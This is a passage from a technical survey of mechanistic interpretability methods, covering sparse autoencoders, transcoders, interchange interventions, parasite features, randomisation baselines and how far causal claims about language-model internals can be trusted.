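The sparsity penalty alone can keep a feature from activating on inputs that its label covers. Suppose a layer represents "plural" and "animal" along two perpendicular directions, so that "cats" has the state $(1, 1)$. Describing this state with two features adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the autoencoder's penalty. A single "plural animal" feature along the diagonal adds only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ and reconstructs the state equally well, so an autoencoder with spare features will tend to learn it. The "plural" feature then doesn't activate on "cats", and ablating it there has no effect, even though the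 noun's number still determines the verb. A researcher who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that plurality didn't matter.

Researchers usually respond by intervening on groups of features, as in the Dallas case. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, an important safeguard. But grouping takes time and judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. Others train "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which are meant to hold broad and narrow features side by side. Using a smaller dictionary also reduces feature splitting, but leaves more of the model's activations in the error terms.

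Retraining can produce a different dictionary, because training starts from random numbers and the loss may not single out one dictionary. For example, if states are spread evenly around a circle and the dictionary has six evenly spaced directions, rotating all six by 20 degrees leaves the loss unchanged. The random starting numbers then determine which set the researcher gets. Interventions would succeed with either set, but "this feature caused the output" would refer to a different direction in each.

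Addition may be a real example of this. According to the five-organisation replication, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because the training loss rewards preserving information but not shape.

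One response is to give up learned dictionaries and use neurons, which at least don't change when a dictionary is retrained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for neurons in its title. Another response is to claim less about individual features. The "Texas" step appeared in two different models with separately trained dictionaries, so it deserves more confidence than any single feature that represents it.

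### Does the replacement compute like the original?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs through a different computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders has a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders collapses these into features in the first layer. This second graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

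The loss encourages this. Suppose seven layers each add the same signal to the residual stream, and each layer's contribution has a value of 1 inside the tanh. The penalty is $7 \tanh(1) \approx 5.3$ for seven separate features, but only $\tanh(\sqrt7) \approx 0.99$ for one feature that writes to all seven layers. Georg Lange and others argue in a 2026 post, which *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites, that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. The lower penalty for a single feature is one way this could happen.

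Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the larger dictionaries did slightly worse. Attention was frozen in both models, so this comparison did not measure errors from attention. On this evidence, a single link in a graph is fairly trustworthy, but a long chain is much less so unless somebody has tested its end points in the original model.

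With 360 active features per token in both cases, *Cross-Layer TopK* raises the replacement score by 0.04 over a version that fixes the number of features in each layer, so less of the graph starts from errors. But the score measures influence inside the replacement model, and a transcoder could reach 1.0 while taking shortcuts that the original model never takes.

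## Interventions that work without revealing the model's own mechanism

A replacement model can give the right output through steps the original model never takes. Similarly, an intervention on the original model can mislead by producing the predicted output through a route that ordinary runs don't use. Trained interventions are especially prone to this, because the training loss in distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards any route to the predicted output.

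### An unused variable that seems to control the output

Suppose a layer's state is $(x, 0)$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 depending on the input, and the output is the second coordinate. The output is then 0 on every input, and $x$ has no effect on it. Patching single neurons gives the correct result. With $(1, 0)$ as the base and $(-1, 0)$ as the source, copying the first neuron gives $(-1, 0)$ and copying the second changes nothing, so the output stays at 0 in both cases.

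Now swap only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

$$\hat h = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The output falls to −1. If we swap the base and the source, it rises to 1. The output now follows the source's value of $x$, a variable that the network doesn't use.

Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is the same for every input. The diagonal patch takes the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second. For a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the output changes by $-2\cos\theta\sin\theta = -\sin 2\theta$. This change is largest in magnitude at 45 degrees, so a search that rewards large effects will choose the diagonal direction.

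The mistake is harder to notice when $x$ does affect the output through another unit. Add a third unit with $h_3 = x$ and let the output be $y = h_3 + 2h_2$, so that $y = x$ on every input. The same diagonal patch on the first two units changes $y$ from 1 to $1 - 2 = -1$, which is the source's output. The recovered fraction is 1, even though $h_3$, the only unit through which $x$ normally acts, still has its base value. The researcher would correctly conclude that $x$ influences the output but would locate that influence in the wrong place.

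In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion. They reported it in language models on indirect object identification and factual recall. They also described a successful case on indirect object identification, in which earlier circuit analysis had already indicated where to look.

### Is it a fault to use an ignored direction?

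*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed. Makelov and his co-authors considered such a patch unfaithful because it uses the model's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu, first author of the Alpaca study, and co-authors including Geiger replied in 2024 that a genuine variable's direction need not be perpendicular to the null space of later layers, so a patch's use of ignored directions does not by itself make it unfaithful.

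The number-and-tense example from the section on distributed variables supports the reply. There, swapping the number direction from the state $(-2, 0)$ into $(2, 0)$ gave $(0, -2)$. Apart from a factor of 2, the states and the diagonal patch are the same as in the illusion. If a later unit reads only the second neuron, the first lies in its null space.

This time the result is correct, because "Today the keys" naturally produces $(0, -2)$ and the later unit responds to the patched state exactly as it would to that prompt. The patch includes the ignored neuron because we need both neurons to separate number from tense. Patching only the second neuron would change nothing, as before, and would wrongly suggest that number does not affect the unit.

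The reply therefore refutes the null-space criterion, but the first example is still misleading because no input ever moves the second coordinate. The two base and source states can't show this, so a researcher has to look at a wider range of inputs. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Wu and his co-authors also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. This point is fair but limited. The diagonal patch does control the output, and it misleads only someone who infers that the network itself controls its output that way.

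### How any network can match any algorithm

Philosophers of mind faced a more general version of this problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a particular computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that preserves the transitions between them. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring that the system divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise by testing interventions as well as ordinary runs.

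Sutter and Minder's paper shows that interventions don't block triviality if the alignment map can be any reversible function at all. Its main theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes it the network's clear first choice.
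4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order of computation, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as all swapped values come from runs on real inputs. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random real-valued weights. The third can fail in theory, because some language models might be unable to rank certain tokens first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

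The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. A layer has only as many natural states as there are inputs and swaps in earlier layers, while each coordinate can take any real value. The map can therefore assign each natural state its own number and write that number into every coordinate. With two coordinates, input 7 becomes $(7, 7)$ and input 12 becomes $(12, 12)$. Swapping the first coordinate from input 12 into input 7 gives $(12, 7)$.

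This pair identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. No ordinary input produces the pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused state. We choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Because the network is continuous, a whole region of states around this one gives the same answer, so every mismatched pair can have its own state and the map stays reversible. The proof then repeats this construction layer by layer.

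A linear map has to translate $(12, 7)$ into the state for input 7 plus five times some fixed vector. It must use the same vector for every other swap of that coordinate, so it can't store a separate answer for each pair.

The theorem leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing from finding one that works. There is no principled rule for weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, and they never settled it.

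### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one by repeating the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones built from reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two algorithms that compute equality relations dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps, as in the original DAS study, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The apparent finding that the network holds the equality relations in early layers and then combines them therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights.

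For one hypothesized algorithm, in which the network carries forward the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the hidden states seem to contain that identity. A trained map can therefore fall far short of the theorem's guarantee.

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence follows the pattern "A and B … A gave it to" or "A and B … B gave it to". It answers B in the first case and A in the second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps at the middle layer, IIA was perfect in models of every size before training, when their weights were random. In the 31- and 70-million-parameter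 models, it was lower after full training.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to do the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including the start, so its score could not be used to tell what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

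These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task. They are possible because IIA is measured on the network's answers after swaps. The map can correct an answer during a swap only if the source and base are different sentences. If they are the same, a reversible map returns the original state and the network gives its ordinary answer. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map supplies part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues note that even linear maps sometimes scored above the model's accuracy.

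### Parasite features

Restricting maps to linear ones rules out the lookup table but still allows a subtler failure, which Sutter and Yao call a parasite feature. In their thought experiment, a competent English language model is given one extra neuron that records the gender of the subject, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The question is whether an experimenter can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

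We can work this out with two coordinates, the inert neuron and the direction that really controls the verb, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" has the state $(-1, -1)$ and "The woman" has $(1, -1)$. When a linear map swaps one of its coordinates, the result always has the form

$$\hat h = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w, \qquad \langle r, w \rangle = 1,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. The map reads the difference between the inputs along $r$ and writes it along $w$. If $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, swapping from "The woman" into "The man" gives

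$$(-1, -1) + 2\,(1, 1) = (1, 1),$$

and the model writes "are". It has responded correctly to a plural state, but the signal that put it there came from a neuron that nothing reads.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A rotation at 45 degrees between the two coordinates would give $(0, 0)$, halfway between singular and plural. If the inert neuron took the values −3 and 3 instead, the rotation would give $(-3, -1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)$, and the model would again write "are". So rotations are less prone to this failure, but it can still happen.

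#### The definition and the conditions

Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature in terms of two unit vectors. A *discriminative direction* $\psi_D$ separates the inputs by some property, so that for some threshold $\delta_D > 0$,

$$\langle \psi_D, h \rangle > \delta_D \ \text{ with the property}, \qquad \langle \psi_D, h \rangle < -\delta_D \ \text{ without it}.$$

A *steering direction* $\psi_S$ controls the output. The network gives one answer whenever $\langle \psi_S, h \rangle > \delta_S$ and the other whenever $\langle \psi_S, h \rangle < -\delta_S$. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$ are causally independent in the network and the map uses differences along $\psi_D$ to move the state along $\psi_S$.

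The definition does not formally specify what "causally independent" means, but Sutter and colleagues believe two conditions are generally sufficient. The directions should concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, and moving along one direction should not shift the decision boundary that the other sets.

Their main theorem says when a linear map can join the two directions. Suppose the map turns each unit of difference along $\psi_D$ into $k$ units of movement along $\psi_S$. Inputs from opposite classes differ by more than $2\delta_D$ along $\psi_D$. If natural states extend up to $M$ from zero along $\psi_S$, a swap between classes is sure to cross the threshold when $2\delta_D k \geq M + \delta_S$. Inputs of the same class differ by at most some spread $\sigma$ along $\psi_D$. If every natural state is at least $\varepsilon$ from a threshold,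 a swap within a class crosses nothing when $\sigma k < \varepsilon$. A suitable $k$ therefore exists if

$$\frac{M + \delta_S}{2\delta_D} < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

For example, if $\delta_D = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.2$, $M = 1$, $\delta_S = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the left side is 0.83 and the right side is 2, so $k = 1$ works. The condition requires the inputs to form tight, well-separated clusters, but it does not require the property to have any role in producing the output. For rotations, a second theorem requires $\delta_D > M + \delta_S$ and a limit on the variation within each class. This is why the inert neuron had to be larger in the example.

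A network that matches the algorithm on every swap must also match it on ordinary inputs, because a swap within a class does not change the answer. In the gender example, the two do not match on ordinary inputs, since the algorithm predicts "The woman … are" and the model writes "is". A score that measures only how far a swap shifts the odds will not detect this mismatch.

### Verbs that follow gender and a carry that adds three

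Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. Their map rotates the whole state, applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swaps one of them. This is only slightly more flexible than a standard rotation, and it lets them plot the two coordinates.

The agreement experiment used maps trained to make the model produce singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, although every subject was singular. The maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the target verb. In Pythia-1B, the more flexible map had strong effects across layers, and a plain rotation had weaker effects. The table gives the best layer in two other models.

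| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 (about 13 times) | 2.46 (about 12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (about 8 times) | 2.83 (about 17 times) |

The same kind of map scored 4.3 for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B, about 74 times the score for the false effects. The false effects are still far from negligible, though they may not be enough to make "are" the more likely verb. In GPT-2 medium, the plain rotation that DAS normally uses did as well as the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasites in that model.

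This case is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number in English. Addition is a more serious case. To add 27 and 64, a person adds the ones digits, carries a one and gets 91. The hypothesis is that a model has an internal variable for the carry. If so, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Llama-3.1-8B does such sums with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, with its best result at layer 20.

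Three further tests suggest that the intervention succeeded by relying on a mechanism the model uses for another task. In one, Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answers changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs.

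They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10, and every number from 1 to 9 worked with at least 96.6% accuracy. Since a map can be trained to make the carry add 3 as readily as 10, success with 10 is poor evidence that the model itself uses the carry to add 10.

Finally, Sutter and colleagues removed the whole plane from the model's state. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, slightly more than when they removed random planes, which left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. They acknowledge that backup components could hide a larger role for the plane.

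The evidence that this map is parasitic is good but not conclusive. A carry and a change of ten are related in ordinary arithmetic, unlike gender and verb number, so the argument depends on the geometry and the control tests. The evidence also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, since Sutter and colleagues point out that the model might represent one non-linearly.

Parasite features are also harder to detect than the first illusion, because they can use a steering direction that is active in ordinary runs, whereas the illusion's second coordinate is inactive on every input. In the gender example, "The women" would produce the altered state $(1, 1)$, so a check for off-distribution states would miss it. The state is unusual only when the prompt is "The man".

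### Does generalisation solve the problem?

Geiger and colleagues tie the question of which mappings to allow to generalisation and prediction. A lookup table does badly by this standard because it only repeats answers the algorithm has already supplied. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* takes a similar view of its own theorem. The map in the proof needs perfect information about the network and its states, which the paper describes as "a form of extreme overfitting", and nothing guarantees that training on limited data will find a map that works on new inputs.

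The experiments support both sides. The learned maps worked on unseen test sentences, so they were not simply memorising sentences. But when the training and test sentences used different names, IIA on the test set was low, apparently because the maps had learned something specific to the names.

Parasite features can pass this test. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make entertainment nouns produce "positive" and food nouns produce "negative", whatever the adjectives. On test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swaps between the two kinds of noun still raised the odds of the target answer by a factor of 37. The map generalised because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that controls its verdict, and the map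 only added an artificial connection between the two.

The available tests therefore catch different failures:

| Test | Lookup-table map | Subspace illusion | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on an untrained network | Catches it | Can miss it | Can miss it |
| Test on new names or words | Caught it for names | Can miss it | Missed it for sentiment |
| Allow only rotations | Prevents it | Does not prevent it | Prevents it in some cases |
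| Train for an effect nobody expects | Catches it | Catches it in the toy case | Caught it for the carry |

A high score on an untrained network removes most of the reason to believe the result on the trained one, though it doesn't prove that result false. A low score is weaker evidence in the result's favor, because an untrained network may lack the clean directions for separating inputs and steering outputs that training creates. An intervention can then use these directions to succeed on the trained network without revealing its mechanism, even though no similar intervention works on the untrained one.

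Restricting the map to rotations kept the carry experiment from producing a false positive, but this restriction can also hide real variables. Researchers who use a more flexible map can report how the score changes with the map's complexity and over the course of training. In Pythia, the linear map's score tracked the model's ability, which fits the idea that the map was picking up something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

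Training for an unexpected effect is more direct because it uses the same network and the same kind of map. In the first example of this section, patching along $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$, so the output rises when the source's $x$ is lower. The same two coordinates could therefore support both the claim that the output follows $x$ and the claim that it moves in the opposite direction.

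Another test is to compare an algorithm's predictions with the model's behaviour when nothing is patched. The gender algorithm makes false predictions about unpatched sentences, which is enough to reject it. The carry algorithm predicts ordinary sums correctly, so a researcher would have to look at the model's rare mistakes. If a coordinate really holds the carry, it should tend to have the wrong value on sums where the model's answer is off by ten, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this of a parasite's coordinate.

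## What an intervention result supports

Swapping a parasite feature really does change the model's answer. The mistake is to conclude that the model uses that feature to choose its answer. Researchers can overreach in the same way with an ordinary, well-designed patch. Suppose one of them copies the number direction from "The keys" into a run on "The key", and the model now prefers "are" to "is". Any of four claims might appear in the write-up:

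1. On this input, the model would have preferred "are" if the state had been the plural one.
2. Across a set of prompts, giving this state its plural value moves the model towards plural verbs on average.
3. This state is the mechanism by which the model chooses the verb's number.
4. The swap will have the same effect on sentences nobody has tested.

One patched run is enough to support a claim about the input tested. A claim about the average effect requires a sample of inputs, and a claim about the mechanism requires evidence against rival mechanisms. Extending the result to new sentences requires some reason to think they resemble the tested ones.

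### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests:

- **Association:** Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** Does setting those activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses?
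- **Counterfactual:** On one particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. A probe that predicts refusals doesn't show that changing the activations would change the refusals. An intervention that changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to bypass refusal.

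When a swap's effect varies across prompts, its average effect can differ from its effect on a single prompt. If a swap raises the logit difference by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, its average effect is zero, although the state mattered on every prompt. In a network, the researcher can see this by looking at the individual results.

### Counterfactuals about a single run

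Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call counterfactual claims about single prompts "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what it would have written if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's recipe for such questions has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** Infer from the observed run any unobserved factors that helped to produce it.
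2. **Action:** Set the activation to its Colosseum value.
3. **Prediction:** Work out the new output with those factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the action, because it lacks the structural causal model that abduction and prediction require.

When a researcher has a network's weights and input, an intervention seems to show what the network would have output, without abduction (inferring unobserved facts from what was observed). Abduction matters in medicine because unrecorded facts about a patient affect the outcome. Asiaee writes a network as a causal model whose only outside variable is the input, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. The researcher can therefore compute the counterfactual output by running the later layers. If the patched run produces "Rome", the model would have written "Rome" under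 that intervention.

Abduction does matter when the model samples its words at random. Suppose the only options are "is" and "are", and the program writes "is" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that word's probability. The model wrote "is" when its probability was 0.9, but a patch would have lowered that to 0.2. Since the random number was below 0.9, the chance that it was also below 0.2, so that the patched model would still have written "is", is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. A researcher who saved the random number can tell for certain which word the patched model would have written.

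A second difficulty arises when the counterfactual is about a concept instead of an activation. "If the model had taken the subject to be plural" doesn't specify which activation values to put into the network. The researcher has to decide which state counts as plural, using an alignment map or a feature label that could be wrong. Joshi and colleagues are right to ask for further assumptions in this case.

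Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims, using 186 claims from 50 papers. They chose the papers to cover the main methods rather than at random. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. The figure is 47.0% if common phrases such as "the circuit" aren't counted as suggesting a higher rung. Language models assigned the rungs, and agreement among seven of them was only moderate (0.56 for the wording of claims, where 1 is perfect agreement). They stress that the study measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are sound.

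The study also puts two different shortcomings on one scale, evidence from too low a rung and failure to rule out rival explanations. Its coding guide places "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that the gap between finding a circuit and showing that it is the only one is not a gap between rungs. Of the 99 claims with a gap, 76 were one rung too high, typically because they described patching results in mechanistic language. Many of those claims need evidence against rival explanations, which a counterfactual about a single run would not provide.

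### One network, many explanations

A claim is identifiable if one answer fits the available evidence better than any other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether the usual standards for explaining a network lead to a single explanation. Its example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that the researchers could list all the candidate explanations.

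Many different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and a single subnetwork often allowed several consistent readings of what its neurons compute. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found both in the same network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), each in more than one place.

A version of the toy network from the first section shows how one circuit can have two readings. Let

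$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2,$$

and read $y > 0.5$ as "true". On the four possible inputs, $(h_1, h_2)$ is only ever (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The last step could therefore be OR or XOR, which differ only when both units are 1. A swap can settle the question. If the base input is (1, 0) and $h_2$ takes its value from the input (0, 1), both units are 1 and $y = 2$. The network answers "true", as OR predicts and XOR doesn't.

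Swaps can't always distinguish between explanations, as the two algorithms with perfect IIA show. But some of the alternatives may be compatible. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Suppose a network computes a variable in its first layer and copies it to the second. Swapping the variable in either layer can give perfect IIA, and both locations are correct. The paper's result is therefore a strong reason not to write "the circuit" after finding one circuit, but a weaker reason to think that most circuits are wrong. Larger networks have too many candidate explanations to enumerate, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

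Researchers can also accept any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour well enough, instead of requiring a unique one. The paper discusses both this option and stricter standards. Researchers who choose this option give up the claim about the mechanism but keep the other claims.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis detected "brain activity" related to the task because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The paper collects reports of such cases from attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery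 and causal abstraction, all on networks with random weights.

Its remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random copies, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a few copies can give a significant result.

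The paper tries this with 100 random copies in three probing experiments:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing would. None did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT.
- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions.
- **Geography:** The word vectors of a small language model, Pythia-160M, already contained enough information to explain about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

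Random layers still pass on a good deal of information about which words a review contains, which a probe can use, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. The comparison measures what training added, which is closer to what most researchers want to know.

These examples all used probes, but the test also works for interventions, with a circuit's faithfulness or an IIA as the score. Comparing alignment maps on trained and untrained networks is an informal version of this test. A significant result shows that the score depends on something the network learned, but other explanations may have the same score.

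The paper illustrates this with two redundant pathways. Components $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is $A$ OR $B$. The usual circuit test sets everything outside the circuit to zero. The table shows which circuits pass that test and which also predict the effect of setting one component to 1 when $X = 0$.

| Circuit | Matches ordinary outputs | Predicts setting $A$ to 1 | Predicts setting $B$ to 1 |
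|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $B$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are equally small and play identical roles. Adding the two interventions leaves only the full circuit. More tests can rule out candidates that fitted perfectly but can't add new ones, so it is always worth adding interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which interventions those are. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one the method happened to return.

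### Unstated assumptions

A researcher who has only one circuit must make assumptions about the alternatives. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three such assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. It also examines whether papers state assumptions like these.

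Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers, which one person coded. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of these assumptions. The other four didn't mention them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three did so in part. The remaining two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate. Lin and Liu don't present these counts as estimates for the whole field.

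Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using only the titles, abstracts and publication details. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how disagreements were resolved. Agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was poor, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, but the coders could not have found one by reading an abstract, so this result adds almost nothing to the evidence from the ten papers.

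Looking for a labelled section can also miss relevant work. Lin and Liu code the indirect object study as having no test that could have falsified its assumptions. But in that study, Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that their circuit includes every pathway. They searched for sets of heads that would show the circuit to be incomplete, and they reported large failures.

Lin and Liu's proposal is still sensible. They ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if it fails. In the indirect object case, following the proposal would have put the failed completeness test next to the claim it weakens.

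### Finding a fact and editing it

After tracing factual recall to the middle-layer MLPs of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edited the weights of those MLPs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it. It compared predictions of edit success based on the choice of layer alone with predictions based on both the layer and the tracing effect. Across several editing methods and several versions of the editing problem, adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

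The choice of layer already accounts for any average difference between layers. The 3.2% therefore measures how much it helps to also know how strongly a particular fact traces to a layer, which is very little. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference, so the result didn't depend on matching the width of the edit to the width of the traced region. Fine-tuning the model on inputs with the same noise that tracing uses gave the strongest positive relationship, but tracing still explained only about 3%.

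One reply is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing asks which states carried the fact in the original run, while editing asks which weights could be changed to produce a different answer. Suppose $s$ is 1 if the prompt names the Space Needle and 0 if noise has hidden the name, and let

$$h_1 = s, \qquad h_2 = w s, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2,$$

where $w = 0$ and a positive $y$ means "Seattle". Restoring $h_1$ in the noisy run raises $y$ from 0 to 1, and restoring $h_2$ does nothing. Tracing correctly finds that only $h_1$ carries the fact. But changing $w$ to −2 makes $y = -1$, so $h_2$ is a perfectly good place to edit.

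According to this reply, tracing is a sound method for finding out what happened in a run, but a tracing result is poor evidence about where to edit. Changing the weights is a new intervention, and researchers have to test it separately.

### Choosing among true causes

Since nearly every activation makes some difference to the logits, researchers have to choose among many true causal claims. In his work on causation in biology, James Woodward discusses three features that make some of these claims more useful than others: stability, specificity and proportionality.

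A causal relationship is *stable* if it still holds when background conditions change. Suppose that copying one neuron's value from "The keys" changes "is" to "are" after "The key" but rarely works after other nouns, while swapping the number direction works after nearly every noun, even when other words separate the noun from the verb. Both interventions identify a cause of "is" in the original run. The direction is the better explanation because the verb's dependence on it is less specific to that sentence.

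*Specificity* concerns how finely a cause controls its effect and how much else it changes. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what you hear than its power switch, though both affect it. Removing the first MLP from a language model might well change the verb, but it would also disrupt almost everything else. A specific intervention on grammatical number should turn "is" into "are" and "was" into "were" without changing the tense.

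A cause is *proportional* to its effect if its description includes all the details that matter to the effect and no others. The exact list of activations after "The key" is too detailed, since "The lock" gives a different list but the same verb. "The model detected a noun" is too broad, because it is also true of "The keys", which gives a different verb. "The state was singular rather than plural" has the right level of detail. Similarly, having at least one B gene explains a guinea pig's black coat better than having exactly BB.

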